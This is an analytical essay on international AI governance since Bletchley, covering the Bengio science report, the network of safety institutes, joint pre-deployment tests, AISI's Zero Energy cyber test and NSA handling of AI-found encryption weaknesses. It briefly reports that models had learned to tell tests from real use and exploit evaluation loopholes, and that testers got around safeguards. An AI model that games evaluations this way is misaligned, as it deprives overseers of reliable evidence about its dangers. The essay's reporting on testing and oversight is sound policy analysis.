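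The inspectors would also have to know whether the model they tested matched the one released. Developers often change a model between an outside test and its release, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out. A national institute on good terms with the company can ask what has changed, but inspectors who answer to rival governments would want proof. One solution is a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a chip that can show which program is running in it. In 2025, however, the version on Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, worked with only one chip at a time, and the largest models need many. Developers could also keep a tamper-proof record of every change, so inspectors could check whether the released model differed only slightly from the one they had tested.

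Next, biologists have to write the questions. Many can be written using only published science and a harmless organism. Questions that cover what security services know about real weapons programmes need experts with security clearance. A national institute can use such experts, but an inspectorate would have to borrow them from a member state, and the other members could learn from the questions which steps that state considers difficult. The state could keep its questions in a sealed system, and Bucknall and colleagues cite early trials of test environments that keep the data private. But the other members would then have to trust a test they could not read.

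Evaluators try to get past the model's safeguards and see how much useful help it gives. They might compare people who use the model with people who have only ordinary sources. The British institute can run these tests without logs. If inspectors from rival states also tested without logs, nobody could later check what they had learned from an unreleased model, including techniques for getting better performance out of it.

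Evaluators then have to judge the answers, and Irving told TIME that evaluations can find dangers but cannot rule them out. They must also decide how much help is too much, and the British institute was still working on such thresholds in January 2025. The members of an inspectorate would have to agree on a threshold before the first test. Otherwise the United States and China would each be tempted to argue for a strict verdict on the other's models and a lenient one on their own.

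Finally, an inspectorate would need a rule about who sees its results. A report that a model gives useful help with a dangerous task would interest thieves as well as regulators. After the summit CSIS expected the British institute to share its work with "friends and competitors alike", but TIME found that the institute often did not publish its results, for security and intellectual property reasons. An inspectorate could tell every member whether a model had passed and give the details only to the company and the American government. If the model failed, only American law could give the inspectorate the power to stop the release.

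Inspectors could avoid most of these problems by checking whether the American institute had followed an agreed procedure, instead of examining the model themselves. The International Civil Aviation Organization checks national regulators in much the same way. Inspectors would not need the weights or the secret questions, and China could have submitted to the same checks. But in November 2023 no government had a procedure for them to check against.

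## The science report: a climate panel without the panel

The like-minded countries agreed on testing in Sunak's session, but ministers from all the countries at Bletchley, including China, agreed to support the State of the Science report, an expert review of research on frontier AI. The report was the closest governments came in 2023 to founding an international body. Sunak took the idea from the IPCC, but the governments behind the AI report cannot elect its chair, decide its outline or approve its summary, as governments do in the IPCC.

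### From a global panel to a British commission

In his speech of 26 October, Sunak proposed "a truly global expert panel" that would publish a report on the state of AI science. The countries and organisations at the summit would nominate its members. Under this plan, the panel itself would have written the report.

By the time Sunak announced on 2 November that "the whole international community" had agreed, the plan had changed. The founding statement, the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), said that Yoshua Bengio would chair the report with help from leading AI academics, and that the panel of national representatives would only advise them. Britain chose Bengio and promised to provide the secretariat. Bengio, a professor in Montreal, had won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, and sat on the UN's Scientific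 Advisory Board. The statement names 29 countries and the EU as supporters, one country more than the Bletchley Declaration, because Mexico supported the report but had not signed the declaration.

Clifford gave MPs a slightly different account of the plan on 8 November, according to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023). He said the panel would provide the scientific expertise, while a secretariat would "physically type the report". Under the rules published three months later, scientists appointed by Bengio would write it.

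Britain did not explain the change, but speed was probably a major reason. The first edition had to be ready for the next summit, about six months away. Clifford told MPs that Britain had been wary of relying on the UN's new advisory body for that summit, because such efforts "traditionally take a long time".

### Who writes and who decides

The rules, in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), date from 1 February 2024. They divide the work as follows:

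1. Each participating country nominates a member of the Expert Advisory Panel. The EU and the UN also have members, and the OECD joined them later.
2. The chair takes the panel's advice and decides the scope.
3. The chair appoints the writers and a separate group of senior advisers.
4. The writers summarise existing research. They may use work that has not gone through peer review, because the field moves quickly, but they must choose good sources and explain where and why experts disagree.
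5. The panel meets at least twice and comments on drafts.
6. The chair and the secretariat try to bring the panel to agreement. If they fail, the chair decides.
7. Panel members who still disagree with the near-final text can have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix.

The chair's authority extends to the "wording in the final version". The secretariat has less formal power, but it helps the chair recruit writers, collects the panel's comments and coordinates the resulting edits. It is based mainly at the British AI Security Institute, with some staff at Mila, Bengio's research institute in Montreal. The British Crown owns the copyright. In the foreword to the first edition, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), Bengio wrote that the British government had agreed to give the scientists complete independence.

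Governments had ruled out policy recommendations from the start. The IPCC has a similar rule, and the UK government acknowledged IPCC practice as an inspiration for its own. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024), a paper from the Carnegie Endowment and the Oxford Martin School, gives the usual reason, which is that a scientific assessment that prescribes policy loses credibility and gets drawn into international politics. At Bletchley, countries already disagreed about whether developers should release powerful models openly, so a report that recommended an answer would probably have lost some supporters.

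### What governments give up without line-by-line approval

According to UNEP, the IPCC's 195 member governments decide the budget, the scope and outline of reports, and who chairs the panel. They also nominate authors, although a bureau of experts makes the selection. The two procedures differ at almost every step:

| Step | IPCC | State of the Science report |
|---|---|---|
| Chair | Governments elect | Britain commissioned |
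| Scope | Governments decide | Chair decides, with the panel's advice |
| Authors | Expert bureau selects from nominations | Chair appoints |
| Government review | Comments on drafts, then approval of the summary | Comments on drafts through nominees |
| Final wording | Governments approve the summary line by line | Chair decides |
| Policy recommendations | None | None |
| Time | Five to seven years | Six months for the interim report, then about a year per edition |

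Governments have some influence even over the long IPCC report, because their delegates negotiate and approve the wording of its summary. The scientists may then have to change the chapters to keep them consistent with the summary, and must list those changes in writing (IPCC, 2024). Panel members for the AI report can object to a phrase but cannot block it.

Line-by-line approval is slow and lets governments weaken the text. In March 2023 the IPCC session that approved its latest synthesis report finished 49 hours late, and IISD, an environmental policy institute, reported complaints about a lack of inclusivity. EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text* describes how the United States, China and Saudi Arabia softened the summary. Governments have also failed more than once to agree on a timetable for the next reports. Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025) reported that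 some wanted the reports in time for a 2028 review of the Paris climate agreement, while others wanted longer to study them before approval.

Similar delays would have made an AI report useless for a summit six months away. Britain avoided them by giving up government endorsement of the text, which is the IPCC's main political advantage. No government has approved any of the AI report's text, and each edition carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported it.

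The UN Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation is a closer precedent than the IPCC. Pouget and colleagues describe a process in which governments supply data and review drafts but do not approve the reports. The UN General Assembly appoints the committee and strengthens its authority by acknowledging its work in resolutions. The AI report has no parent organisation that could do this. Pouget and colleagues also doubt that such limited government involvement would suit AI, because radiation science is fairly stable and the committee avoids safety standards and economic benefits.

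### The editions

The interim report came out in May 2024, in time for the Seoul summit. Seventy-five experts contributed, including nominees from 30 countries (New Zealand had joined the original supporters), the EU and the UN. They covered only general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks, and described research on it as "not yet settled science". Some expected progress to slow, while others thought extremely rapid progress was possible or likely.

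Bengio kept companies out of the interim report to avoid conflicts of interest. Ireland's nominee, Ciarán Seoighe, was the only panel member with a recorded dissent. He found the general tone "excessively negative" and feared that policymakers would think the outlook was bleak whatever they did. He also wanted later editions to cover AI's effects on education, democracy and fundamental rights.

The first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), followed on 29 January 2025, shortly before the Paris summit. The number of experts had grown to 96, and the OECD now had a nominee. The writers added a discussion of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and drew more attention to gaps in the evidence. Companies could now review the text, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the Chinese developer Zhipu did.

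The writers published two shorter updates in the following year because AI was changing too fast for an annual report. The second full edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), involved more than 100 experts and appeared on 3 February 2026, two weeks before a summit in India. The writers narrowed the subject to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities. They dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental harm, partly to avoid duplicating the work of the UN's new scientific panel. They also added more specific scenarios and forecasts, using research by the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute.

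The report found that although evaluation had advanced since 2023, reliable results had become harder to get from the testing that allied governments had agreed on at Bletchley. Models had become better at telling a test from real use and at exploiting loopholes in evaluations, so testers could miss dangerous abilities before release. In 2025, several companies also released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

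The United States is also missing from the second edition's list of 29 countries with nominees. It still had a nominee, a Commerce Department lawyer, as recently as July 2025. Bengio confirmed that the American government had commented on earlier drafts but declined to back the final version.

### Why China could take part

Chinese scientists have taken an active part in the report. Yi Zeng, who chaired a roundtable at Bletchley, has been China's nominee throughout. Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University have been senior advisers for every edition, and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, has been one of the writers.

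The report avoided the problems that kept China out of the testing agreement. Its writers use published work, so China and the United States could both contribute without revealing secrets or unreleased models. The report places no duties on governments or companies. China, which had complained about exclusive clubs, had the same formal standing as the United States.

Clifford told MPs he expected governments to nominate outside experts, mostly academics, and thought this would let all 28 countries "participate in an equal way". Kenya and Rwanda each had one nominee, as did the countries with frontier companies. But nominees only advise. The writers shape the text far more, and most of them came from North American and British institutions.

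The nominees were also less independent of governments than Clifford had hoped. The panel list in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report*, updated in July 2025, includes France's national coordinator for AI, an adviser in the EU's AI Office and the chief scientific adviser of the British department that hosts the secretariat. Japan nominated the chief technology officer of Sony, although Clifford had said that governments should avoid people with big commercial interests. Officials can still be useful, because members are supposed to promote the findings in their own countries and a senior official may do that better than a professor. Their presence also gives governments some of the involvement they have in the IPCC, without a veto.

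The United States left the panel, although China had seemed the more difficult partner in 2023. Taking part required little commitment, which had made it easy for China to join and also made it easy for the United States to leave. The American government's reasons are unclear. It had withdrawn from the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization the month before, which suggests a general retreat from international cooperation, but it may also have disliked the report's content. The immediate loss was small, since American academics still helped to write the report and American companies, now including OpenAI, still reviewed it. But the government with the most influence over frontier companies no longer had a representative on the panel.

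### Out of date on publication?

At the hearing on 8 November 2023, Aaron Bell, a Conservative MP, asked Clifford whether the report would be "instantly outdated", given how long 28 people take to agree on a text. Clifford replied that the organisers had scheduled the next summit after six months instead of twelve for this reason. He also thought the timing was lucky because the report would describe the science just before companies released their next generation of models.

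The interim report arrived on schedule, partly because the chair could settle disagreements. But Bell's worry was justified. Work on the first full edition finished on 5 December 2024. Before it came out in January, OpenAI published early test results for a new model, o3, including a breakthrough on an abstract reasoning test that many experts, including Bengio, had recently thought out of reach. Bengio added a note at the front advising readers to remember that AI had gained capabilities since the experts wrote their risk assessments.

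The second edition also aged quickly. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, and that at least 700 million people used leading AI systems every week. Both figures were well out of date by the end of the year. Findings about the limits of testing or the gaps in evidence may last longer. An IPCC assessment, which takes five to seven years, would have missed several generations of models, but even an annual report is not enough for a government that wants to know what the newest models can do.

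### Can one report do the whole job?

Pouget and colleagues praised the interim report as the most significant step so far towards a global understanding of the risks of advanced AI, but argued in August 2024 that no single organisation could produce everything governments needed. A report that includes many countries and topics gains political support but becomes slower and less focused. Relying strictly on peer-reviewed research leaves out the newest results, many of which companies keep to themselves. Close government involvement makes findings harder to ignore but can also dilute them.

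They saw these trade-offs in the British-led report. It covered risks but left out benefits, which many countries cared about at least as much. It involved only a few dozen countries, most of them rich, and had no way to use classified or company data. They also criticised Britain for setting the procedures on its own. The UK government (2025) has since said that the chair and the panel agreed the procedures, but panel members could hardly have negotiated the chair's power over the text on equal terms with the government that had appointed him.

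The proposed solution was two reports. The UN would run a slow, broad assessment with member states closely involved, as in the IPCC, while independent scientists would write a yearly report on advanced AI. By 2026 governments had something like this arrangement, with the UN's scientific panel alongside a narrower report led by Bengio.

Pouget and colleagues also wanted an international organisation to take over the yearly report from Britain, and considered three hosts. The network of national AI safety institutes had the right expertise but few members outside a group of friendly, mostly wealthy countries. The OECD had experience producing annual reports, but China was unlikely to become an equal partner there. The International Science Council, a non-governmental federation of scientific bodies, was the most independent and inclusive but had less reliable funding. Britain agreed with the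 other countries to keep running the secretariat until they found a suitable long-term host, and Britain still provided most of the staff for the 2026 edition.

Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher who helped write all three editions, thinks they lack a way to create scientific consensus. The writers can report where experts already agree, whereas IPCC authors meet repeatedly to reason towards agreement and use standard probability terms to express the remaining uncertainty. In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, Bommasani (2025) proposes that NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, build that consensus. He would leave the report as it is, since it already takes more than a hundred people many months. He acknowledges that NeurIPS depends heavily on industry funding, and agreement among researchers there would not commit governments to anything.

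The free-market critics of an IPCC for AI distrusted official scientific consensus altogether. In 2023 they had complained about groupthink and about governments choosing sympathetic authors. The State of the Science report is less open to these objections than the IPCC, because governments do not choose its writers, who must explain their disagreements. Contributors have included Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton, who are well known for criticising exaggerated claims about AI. But the procedure gives a great deal of power to one scientist, Bengio, who had publicly warned that AI might threaten humanity's existence. Seoighe's complaint about the tone suggests that not everyone was satisfied with the balance.

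Pressure could also come from people who want to play risks down. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a paper based on an expert workshop, notes that frontier developers have strong commercial and geopolitical reasons to present their systems' risks conservatively. Participants saw the appeal of an IPCC for AI, but such a body would be hard to protect from this pressure without losing the legitimacy of broad participation. They also wanted an independent organisation through which companies could share safety information, like NASA's reporting system for aviation, which exists because companies hesitated to give data directly to regulators. A similar organisation could help the writers of the AI report get company data, though not state secrets.

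### How governments have used it

Governments have mostly used the report at the summits. Each edition was published in time for a summit, with forewords by a British minister and a minister from the host country. The hosts did not always share the report's priorities. In his foreword to the 2026 edition, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, connected AI safety with inclusion and fair access to computing power, while the report was narrowing its scope to the risks of frontier AI.

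The report's foreword did not oblige a summit to act on the findings. The Taipei Times (2025) reported that after the Paris summit of February 2025, Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, complained that governments should at least have addressed the report's security concerns. Governments had received the full edition less than two weeks before the summit opened.

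Some governments also recommend the report at home. The Australian government's *International AI safety report 2025* (2025) presents it as scientific information for policymaking and names the Australians who contributed. This is evidence that officials circulate the report, but not that any government changed a law or decision because of it.

The IPCC's first report appeared when governments were preparing a climate convention, so its findings had an obvious use. The AI report went to summits that produced voluntary commitments. However, a report can influence governments without formal status or an international parent organization. Pouget and colleagues give the example of the Stern Review of 2006, a study of the economics of climate change. The British government commissioned it on its own, and the UN later used it in its climate work.

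## Bilateral agreements and the network of institutes

The allied governments at Bletchley had agreed to share test results, exchange staff and work on common methods, but left the details for later. Britain and the United States settled some of them on 1 April 2024, when Donelan and Raimondo signed a memorandum of understanding, which is not legally binding.

### The memorandum of April 2024

According to the summary in the UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), the two institutes intended to:

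- develop a shared approach to evaluating models, including methods and infrastructure
- run at least one joint test on a model that the public could already use
- work together on technical safety research
- explore exchanges of staff
- share information "in accordance with national laws and regulations, and contracts"

Both governments also planned to make similar arrangements with other countries and to work with them on international standards for safety testing.

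The only numerical target was one joint test, which was easy to meet because the institutes could examine a public model without a company's permission. The mention of contracts weakens the promise to share information. The institutes depended on agreements with companies for access to unreleased models, and a company could let one institute test a model on condition that it told nobody else, including the other institute. The summary also contains no promise of funding or commitment to act if a test found something dangerous.

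Britain and the United States could sign the memorandum within five months of Bletchley because it required little of anyone outside their two departments. Neither the Senate nor Parliament had to approve it, and both institutes already existed. Raimondo had announced the partnership in her Bletchley speech, and the two countries had decades of practice in sharing far more sensitive intelligence. The agreement took effect immediately, according to the US Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety*, but either government could drop it without breaking any law.

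Britain made several other agreements of this kind in 2024:

- **France, 29 February:** a partnership between the British institute and Inria, the French national institute for computer science
- **Canada, 20 May:** shared expertise, staff secondments and joint research
- **Singapore, 6 November:** joint research and work towards common testing methods

The bilateral agreements gave Britain a little of the central position that Downing Street had wanted in June 2023, but each partner dealt with Britain separately and none had a say in how the British institute worked.

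### From Seoul to San Francisco

The next step was to connect the institutes. On 21 May 2024, at the Seoul summit, the leaders of ten countries and the European Union signed the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (UK government, 2024). The signatories were the same as those of the Bletchley testing agreement, which the statement cites. Raimondo launched a network of institutes at the same summit.

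Germany and Italy had signed in Seoul and were potential members, but in September Raimondo and Secretary of State Antony Blinken announced that Kenya would take the last place for the time being (CSIS, *The AI Safety Institute International Network*, 2024). The lack of a national institute can't fully explain their absence, because Australia was a founding member and announced its own institute only in November 2025. Kenya was the only member that was not a rich country. China was not a member, and the association that Chinese research institutions formed in February 2025 as their counterpart to the foreign institutes has not joined either.

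The network held its first meeting in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. Its mission statement (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024) described the members as "technical organisations" that aim to advance AI safety. They planned to cooperate on research, testing and guidance for interpreting tests, and to include countries at all levels of development. The United States took the chair, according to a notice from the American National Standards Institute, *U.S. Launches International AI Safety Network with Global Partners* (2024). The meeting focused on synthetic content (images, sound and text made by AI), testing large general-purpose models, and assessing risk.

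Shortly before the meeting, *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) had advised members to choose urgent work that several institutes could do better together than apart. It particularly recommended agreeing on what should go into companies' safety frameworks, the documents in which developers set out how they will handle dangerous capabilities. Members issued a joint statement on risk assessment, but it listed general qualities, such as transparency and reproducibility, and set no threshold at which a model would be too dangerous to release. Most of the new money went to synthetic content, a real problem but not the one that had brought governments to Bletchley. Researchers could study synthetic content without discussing weapons, which made it politically easier to work on.

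An international body has member states, a mandate and staff of its own, and the network falls short on all three. Its members are institutes and government offices, which can compare methods but cannot commit their governments. Those offices wrote the mission statement themselves, whereas the IPCC got its mandate from the governing bodies of two UN organisations. Employees of the national institutes do the work. The network also has no common budget. The US Department of Commerce's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch* announced more than $11 million, but this was for research on synthetic content. Members have published no voting rule, so presumably they must all accept anything issued in the network's name.

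Governments could have filled some of these gaps cheaply and without a treaty, as they did for the IPCC.

### What the members tested together

The network reported its first joint test at the San Francisco meeting. American, British and Singaporean testers examined Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model from Meta. They tested its general academic knowledge, its performance in several languages, and whether it invented facts when asked to answer only from a given text. The exercise was mainly a check on the testers, who found that apparently minor choices, such as how they ran the model and worded the questions, could change the scores. Two institutes could therefore disagree about a model's safety merely because they had set up the test differently, which governments need to know if they want to rely on each other's results.

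Members ran two larger exercises in the first half of 2025. In the first, they tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including Kiswahili, Telugu and Farsi, using thousands of translated prompts about matters such as privacy and violent crime. The models' safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker outside English. The testers also used a language model to grade the answers, but its grades were so unreliable that people had to check them. The second exercise covered AI agents, which carry out tasks using software tools. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the work on cyberattacks. In both exercises, the testers were more interested in the method than in the scores. They concluded from the second that evaluators must read through the steps an agent took, since an agent can fail a dangerous task because of a faulty tool and look safer than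 it is.

At Bletchley, governments had promised pre-deployment testing, but the three exercises used published models and mostly public questions. They therefore did not require members to reveal secrets or companies to hand over unreleased products.

The British and American institutes went further on their own, testing two models together before release. In November 2024 they published a joint evaluation of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and in December one of OpenAI's o1. Each institute ran its own tests of biological knowledge, cyber skills and software development, compared the results with those of earlier models, and discussed them with the other. They also tested Claude's safeguards, which both institutes could get around in most cases. On 40 public cybersecurity challenges, the American institute found that o1 solved 45 percent, against 35 percent for the best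 earlier model in the comparison. It also solved three cryptography puzzles that none of the other models could. The institutes warned that they had worked with limited time and resources, and that the results were preliminary.

The memorandum had promised one joint test of a public model, but within nine months the two institutes had tested two unreleased models. The vague wording had evidently not limited them, and they could move quickly because each test needed the agreement of only two governments and one company. The same trust did not extend to the other eight members of the network, at least in public.

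### New names and new missions

Three months after the San Francisco meeting, the governments that had done most to create the network began to redefine their institutes. In Britain, Labour had won the election of July 2024 and kept Sunak's institute. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the new technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI). He said it would deal with serious risks that affect security, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and other crime, and not with bias or freedom of speech. The institute had already spent much of its time on these security risks, so its work changed less than the new name suggests.

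The American changes were larger, and the administration made them without Congress. Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on his first day in office, 20 January 2025, ending the legal basis on which companies had reported their test results. On 3 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It would still make voluntary agreements with companies and test models for threats to national security, including cyber and biological ones. But it would also assess the AI systems of foreign adversaries and represent American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by other governments. That last task would probably include opposing an international inspectorate.

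Joint work with Britain nevertheless continued. In September 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each described months of tests by both institutes. The American institute had found two security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that an attacker could combine to take over a user's computer session, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. The British institute had looked for ways around the safeguards against biological misuse. Later that month the two governments signed a technology agreement that included cooperation between the institutes. In December, newspapers reported that the United States had suspended the agreement because of trade disputes unrelated to model testing.

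The network also changed its name. At a meeting in San Diego in early December 2025, it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. In the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, dated 9 December, ministers attributed the new name to the network's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development, and said that public trust was vital for people to adopt AI. Hersey and Yoo (2025), in *Global AI safety network latest to drop ‘safety’ from name*, described the change as part of a wider trend. A name about measurement was easier for the Trump administration to accept, although neither government gave this as the reason.

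All ten founding members still belonged when the network met in Seoul in 2026, during a machine learning conference, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). By then members had completed their first guidance document. It advises independent evaluators on four matters:

1. how to define what a test is for and choose suitable benchmarks
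2. how to make results comparable, for example by using the same settings and scoring rules
3. how to bring out a model's full ability, so that a weak result is not just the product of a weak attempt
4. how to keep logs and find errors

The network published its first guidance about three years after Jack Clark told the Security Council that there were no best practices for testing frontier systems. The guidance complements an earlier American document from NIST. It is useful, and an international standards body would do similar work, but evaluators are free to ignore it and companies have no duty to submit models to those who follow it.

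Members also published papers on questions they had not settled. The Canadian institute argued that evaluators should share as much as possible about their methods but withhold details that could help someone misuse a model, such as biological or cyber test questions. The French institute advised evaluators with little time or computing power to first ask which decision a test will inform and what result would change that decision. This advice matters most to small institutes, which cannot test everything.

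### One government changes course

Critics of a purely national arrangement could cite 2025 as proof that it was fragile. A single election turned the American institute from a founder of international cooperation into an opponent of foreign rules, and within a year the network had changed its name and replaced its American leadership.

The other members carried on, and the United States stayed in the network even though it left the panel of Bengio's report. One possible reason is that common measurements help American companies sell their models abroad, whereas a report about risks does not. Britain could take over the coordination because it already had the staff and the money, which came from its own taxpayers.

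It is also doubtful that an international organisation would have kept the United States as a member. In January 2025 Trump began to withdraw the country from the World Health Organization, which has a constitution, a headquarters and thousands of staff, and the WHO lost its largest government contributor. The United States might also have left a new AI agency in London or Geneva, which would then have had to cut its staff, whereas the network had no common budget to lose. But an agency with a large staff might have been harder to redirect to a new mission, because the other member states would have had to agree.

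The network has therefore lasted, though partly because it demands so little that no government has much reason to leave. It would lose much more if the United States left than if Canada or Kenya did, since most frontier companies are American. The British institute has no legal right to see their models. If the US government told OpenAI to stop sharing unreleased models with the institute, Britain could only protest. There is no sign that the US government has done so, and in November 2026 the institute had deeper access to an American model than British officials had asked for at Bletchley.

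### Zero Energy

From 10 to 13 November 2026, AISI tested an unreleased version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop the model from helping with cyberattacks. The test, described in AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), used a simulated company network called Zero Energy. In earlier simulations, AISI had planted a vulnerability for models to find. This time it planted none and followed good defensive practice, so the models had to find a way in themselves, if one existed.

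The institute had spent five months on the network with the security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had reviewed the design, as Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The results were as follows:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
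| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The two successful models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its simulations before. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." The test was easier than a real attack in some respects, because nobody was defending the network and a setup error had given the models more access at the start than the institute intended.

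Few bodies could have run this test, mostly for the reasons British ministers gave in 2023 for setting up a national institute. A company trusted the institute with an unreleased model that had no safeguards, and a government security agency checked the simulated network. The institute could also publish quickly, without asking ten governments to approve the text. On 1 December, the day the results came out, the NCSC warned in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that frontier models had changed the risks for all organisations. Foreign governments could read the findings as soon as British companies could, which is close to the "international offer" that Dowden had promised at the UN.

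Britain's test of GPT-6.2 Astra, an American model, also went beyond the allies' agreement at Bletchley, where each government took responsibility for models developed in its own country.

However, AISI had no say in whether OpenAI released the model. OpenAI rated its cyber capability "Critical", the highest level on the company's own scale, and launched it a few days after the four-day test. AISI published results supporting that rating about two weeks after the launch. The public version had its safeguards on, so customers could not simply repeat what AISI had done. But a government that learned of the danger from AISI's website had no time to prepare before the model went on sale.

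### The encryption findings

In the same autumn, while testing unreleased models, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The findings were not public at the time. In a joint statement on 5 December, the companies wrote that they had promptly reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when" (Anthropic, 2026). The statement mentions no other government.

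The first public notice came from Washington on 2 December. The National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, and two other federal offices said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting cryptography in current use, according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026). The three offices saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. These newer methods rest on different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses.

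Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, told journalists on 3 December that the discovery was new and valid. The NCSC had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels, and Britain knew more about it than the public did. Whitehouse would not name the algorithms, and said that questions about who had made the discovery and why the details were secret were "for NSA".

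Even the country with the best-equipped AI institute outside the United States learned of the year's most sensitive finding from an American agency, through the Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership much older than the Bletchley process. Neither country's AI institute was among those that spoke publicly about the finding, and nothing published shows that the network of institutes was involved. The Five Eyes also includes Australia, Canada and New Zealand. France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea belong to the network but not to the Five Eyes. Washington may have told some of them privately, since governments rarely announce such briefings.

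European governments reacted within days. German authorities joined the American and British calls for a faster transition, according to *'Don't panic': Cryptography experts urge action, not alarm, over AI warnings* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Claessens (2026) writes in *Menace de l'IA sur la cryptographie* that the European Commission said it shared the American concerns and that German officials did not rule out shorter deadlines. It is unclear from these statements whether German or Commission officials knew what the weaknesses were. Clark and Roussi (2026), in *The US encryption push unnerves Europe’s cybersecurity apparatus*, report that European officials and researchers fear having to rely on American intelligence agencies as the final judge of whether their digital infrastructure is secure.

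A government without the details can still protect itself by starting to replace old encryption now, because the post-quantum standards are public. But it can't judge how urgent this is or which systems to replace first. The NSA told operators of its most sensitive networks to accelerate immediately, while the NCSC, which also had classified information, kept its existing deadline of the end of 2030 for the highest-priority systems. Their advice may be consistent, since the two agencies were addressing different audiences, but a ministry in Nairobi or Seoul that knows only the public statements can't tell.

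The United States may be deciding which models can be released as well as what to disclose. Constantin (2026), in *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute*, writes that Axios described the NSA's oversight of unreleased models as working like "a secret regulatory regime" and reported that the administration had rejected or pulled back several models. If this is right, one government now has a power over frontier models that nobody at Bletchley was willing to give to an international body, and other countries cannot see how it uses that power.

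An international body would not necessarily have learned of the weaknesses sooner. Anthropic and OpenAI could hardly have given a way to break current encryption to an organisation that included Russia and China, and sharing it with even a smaller group of allies would have raised the risk of a leak. But Whitehouse confirmed that the discovery was real without revealing what it was. A few experts with security clearances from several countries could do the same for governments that can now only rely on what American and British intelligence agencies tell them.

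## Attempts at an international body since 2024

Some of the obstacles of 2023 might have been specific to that year, when most governments were new to the subject and Britain had only months to prepare a summit. Lasting obstacles should have reappeared in later attempts, which had other sponsors, more time and more evidence of danger. The UN considered an AI agency but founded a scientific panel instead. China founded an organisation in Shanghai. In September 2026, a group of national leaders asked UN members to explore creating an institution with a role in verification.

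### The UN advisory body's answer

Guterres had asked his High-Level Advisory Body on AI to consider what a new international agency might do, what form it might take and when. Its 38 members included academics, officials and executives from Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. In their final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, which the United Nations published in September 2024, they decided not to recommend an agency for the time being.

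They wrote that the case for an agency with powers to monitor, verify and enforce "has not been made thus far", and that member states had shown little interest in "an expensive new organization". They had also limited themselves to what the UN could realistically achieve within a year. Like other critics of the IAEA model, they doubted the nuclear analogy, because the IAEA's bargain concerned weapons that are expensive to build and difficult to hide, and they expected weaponised AI to be neither.

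*Governing AI for Humanity*, the 2024 final report of the UN's advisory body on AI, recommended a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue, an exchange for technical standards, help for poorer countries and a small AI office in the UN Secretariat. It did not recommend an international AI agency. Its main argument for involving the UN was representation, since 118 countries belonged to none of seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN, one of which was the Bletchley Declaration.

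The advisory body also described three situations in which governments might need an agency after all: developers are about to build systems that nobody could control or contain, someone deploys systems that nobody can trace to a person, company or state, or AI shows signs of superintelligence. An agency could then set safety standards, investigate incidents and verify that states kept their obligations. The members warned that governments might respond too late if they waited for a threat to emerge, and hoped that the panel and the dialogue would keep the world from being surprised. But an early warning is of limited use if governments then need several years to found the agency.

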